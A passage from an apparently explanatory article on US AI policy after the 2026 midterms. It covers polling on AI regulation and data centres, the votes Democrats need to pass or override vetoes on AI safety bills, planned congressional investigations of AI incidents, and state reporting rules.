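Interviewing more people would not solve this. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) used a voter poll that questioned tens of thousands of people and had a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. That margin measures the chance error in who gets interviewed, but not how people interpreted the questions.

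But attitudes to the two subjects are connected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed a data centre being built in their community. People who thought AI did more harm than good were opposed, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. Some of the opposition may therefore reflect a wider dislike of AI, but this doesn't show whether these voters want audits, a ban or lower electricity bills.

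Polls that ask about AI separately give better evidence of what people want. In an October survey cited by The National Law Review, 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, and AP-NORC's September poll also found widespread concern about the pace of development. A safety law would probably be popular, but neither poll shows that people chose a candidate because of this issue. Each poll was also taken only once, so neither can show whether opinion changed after July. Pollsters could learn more by asking about data centres and model safety separately, and by repeating their questions before and after an incident.

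### What can Democrats do from January?

Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. The table assumes that every member votes and that all the Democrats agree.

| Goal | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold hearings and issue subpoenas | Control of the committee | None |
| Pass most bills | 218 in the House; 60 in the Senate to end debate | None in the House; 4 in the Senate |
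| Override a veto | 290 in the House; 67 in the Senate | 31 in the House; 11 in the Senate |

Investigations are the easiest step. The House Democrats who could only send letters in August will be able to subpoena documents and testimony about the incidents. A company could still fight a subpoena in court, and Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute anyone for contempt of Congress. Subpoenas also mainly cover what has already happened, so Congress would have to pass a law to require every developer to report future incidents within 48 hours.

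The investigators will also have to divide their time between the incidents and other subjects. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers have promised to examine. In late November, many of the promises concerned Nvidia, including its chip sales to China and the White House's part in reinstating its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

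It may not be hard to find four Republican senators to support a modest bill. Hawley has sponsored several AI bills, and Senator John Kennedy planned in September to seek quick passage of his bill requiring a "kill switch" controlled by companies, as Everett and Gold reported. Democrats may have more trouble agreeing among themselves. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Others want a federal charter for AI companies, like those for banks, or a ban on models that can improve themselves. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed SB 1047, joins the House in January and wants independently verified safety standards with fines for violations.

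The veto is the larger obstacle. Even if all eight Republicans in the new caucus returned and voted to override a veto, the House would need 23 more votes. Democrats could instead attach a safety rule to the NDAA or a spending bill. Trump might also accept a limited law, since the accord he signed allows for later regulation and his party has just lost badly. The National Law Review nevertheless wrote after the summer that comprehensive legislation may be out of reach "absent a major AI incident", so it evidently didn't consider the attack on Hugging Face major enough.

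Neither a US Senate filibuster nor a presidential veto can block a state bill. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more state governments. The next binding rule to take effect is New York's 72-hour reporting requirement, which starts on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress meets.
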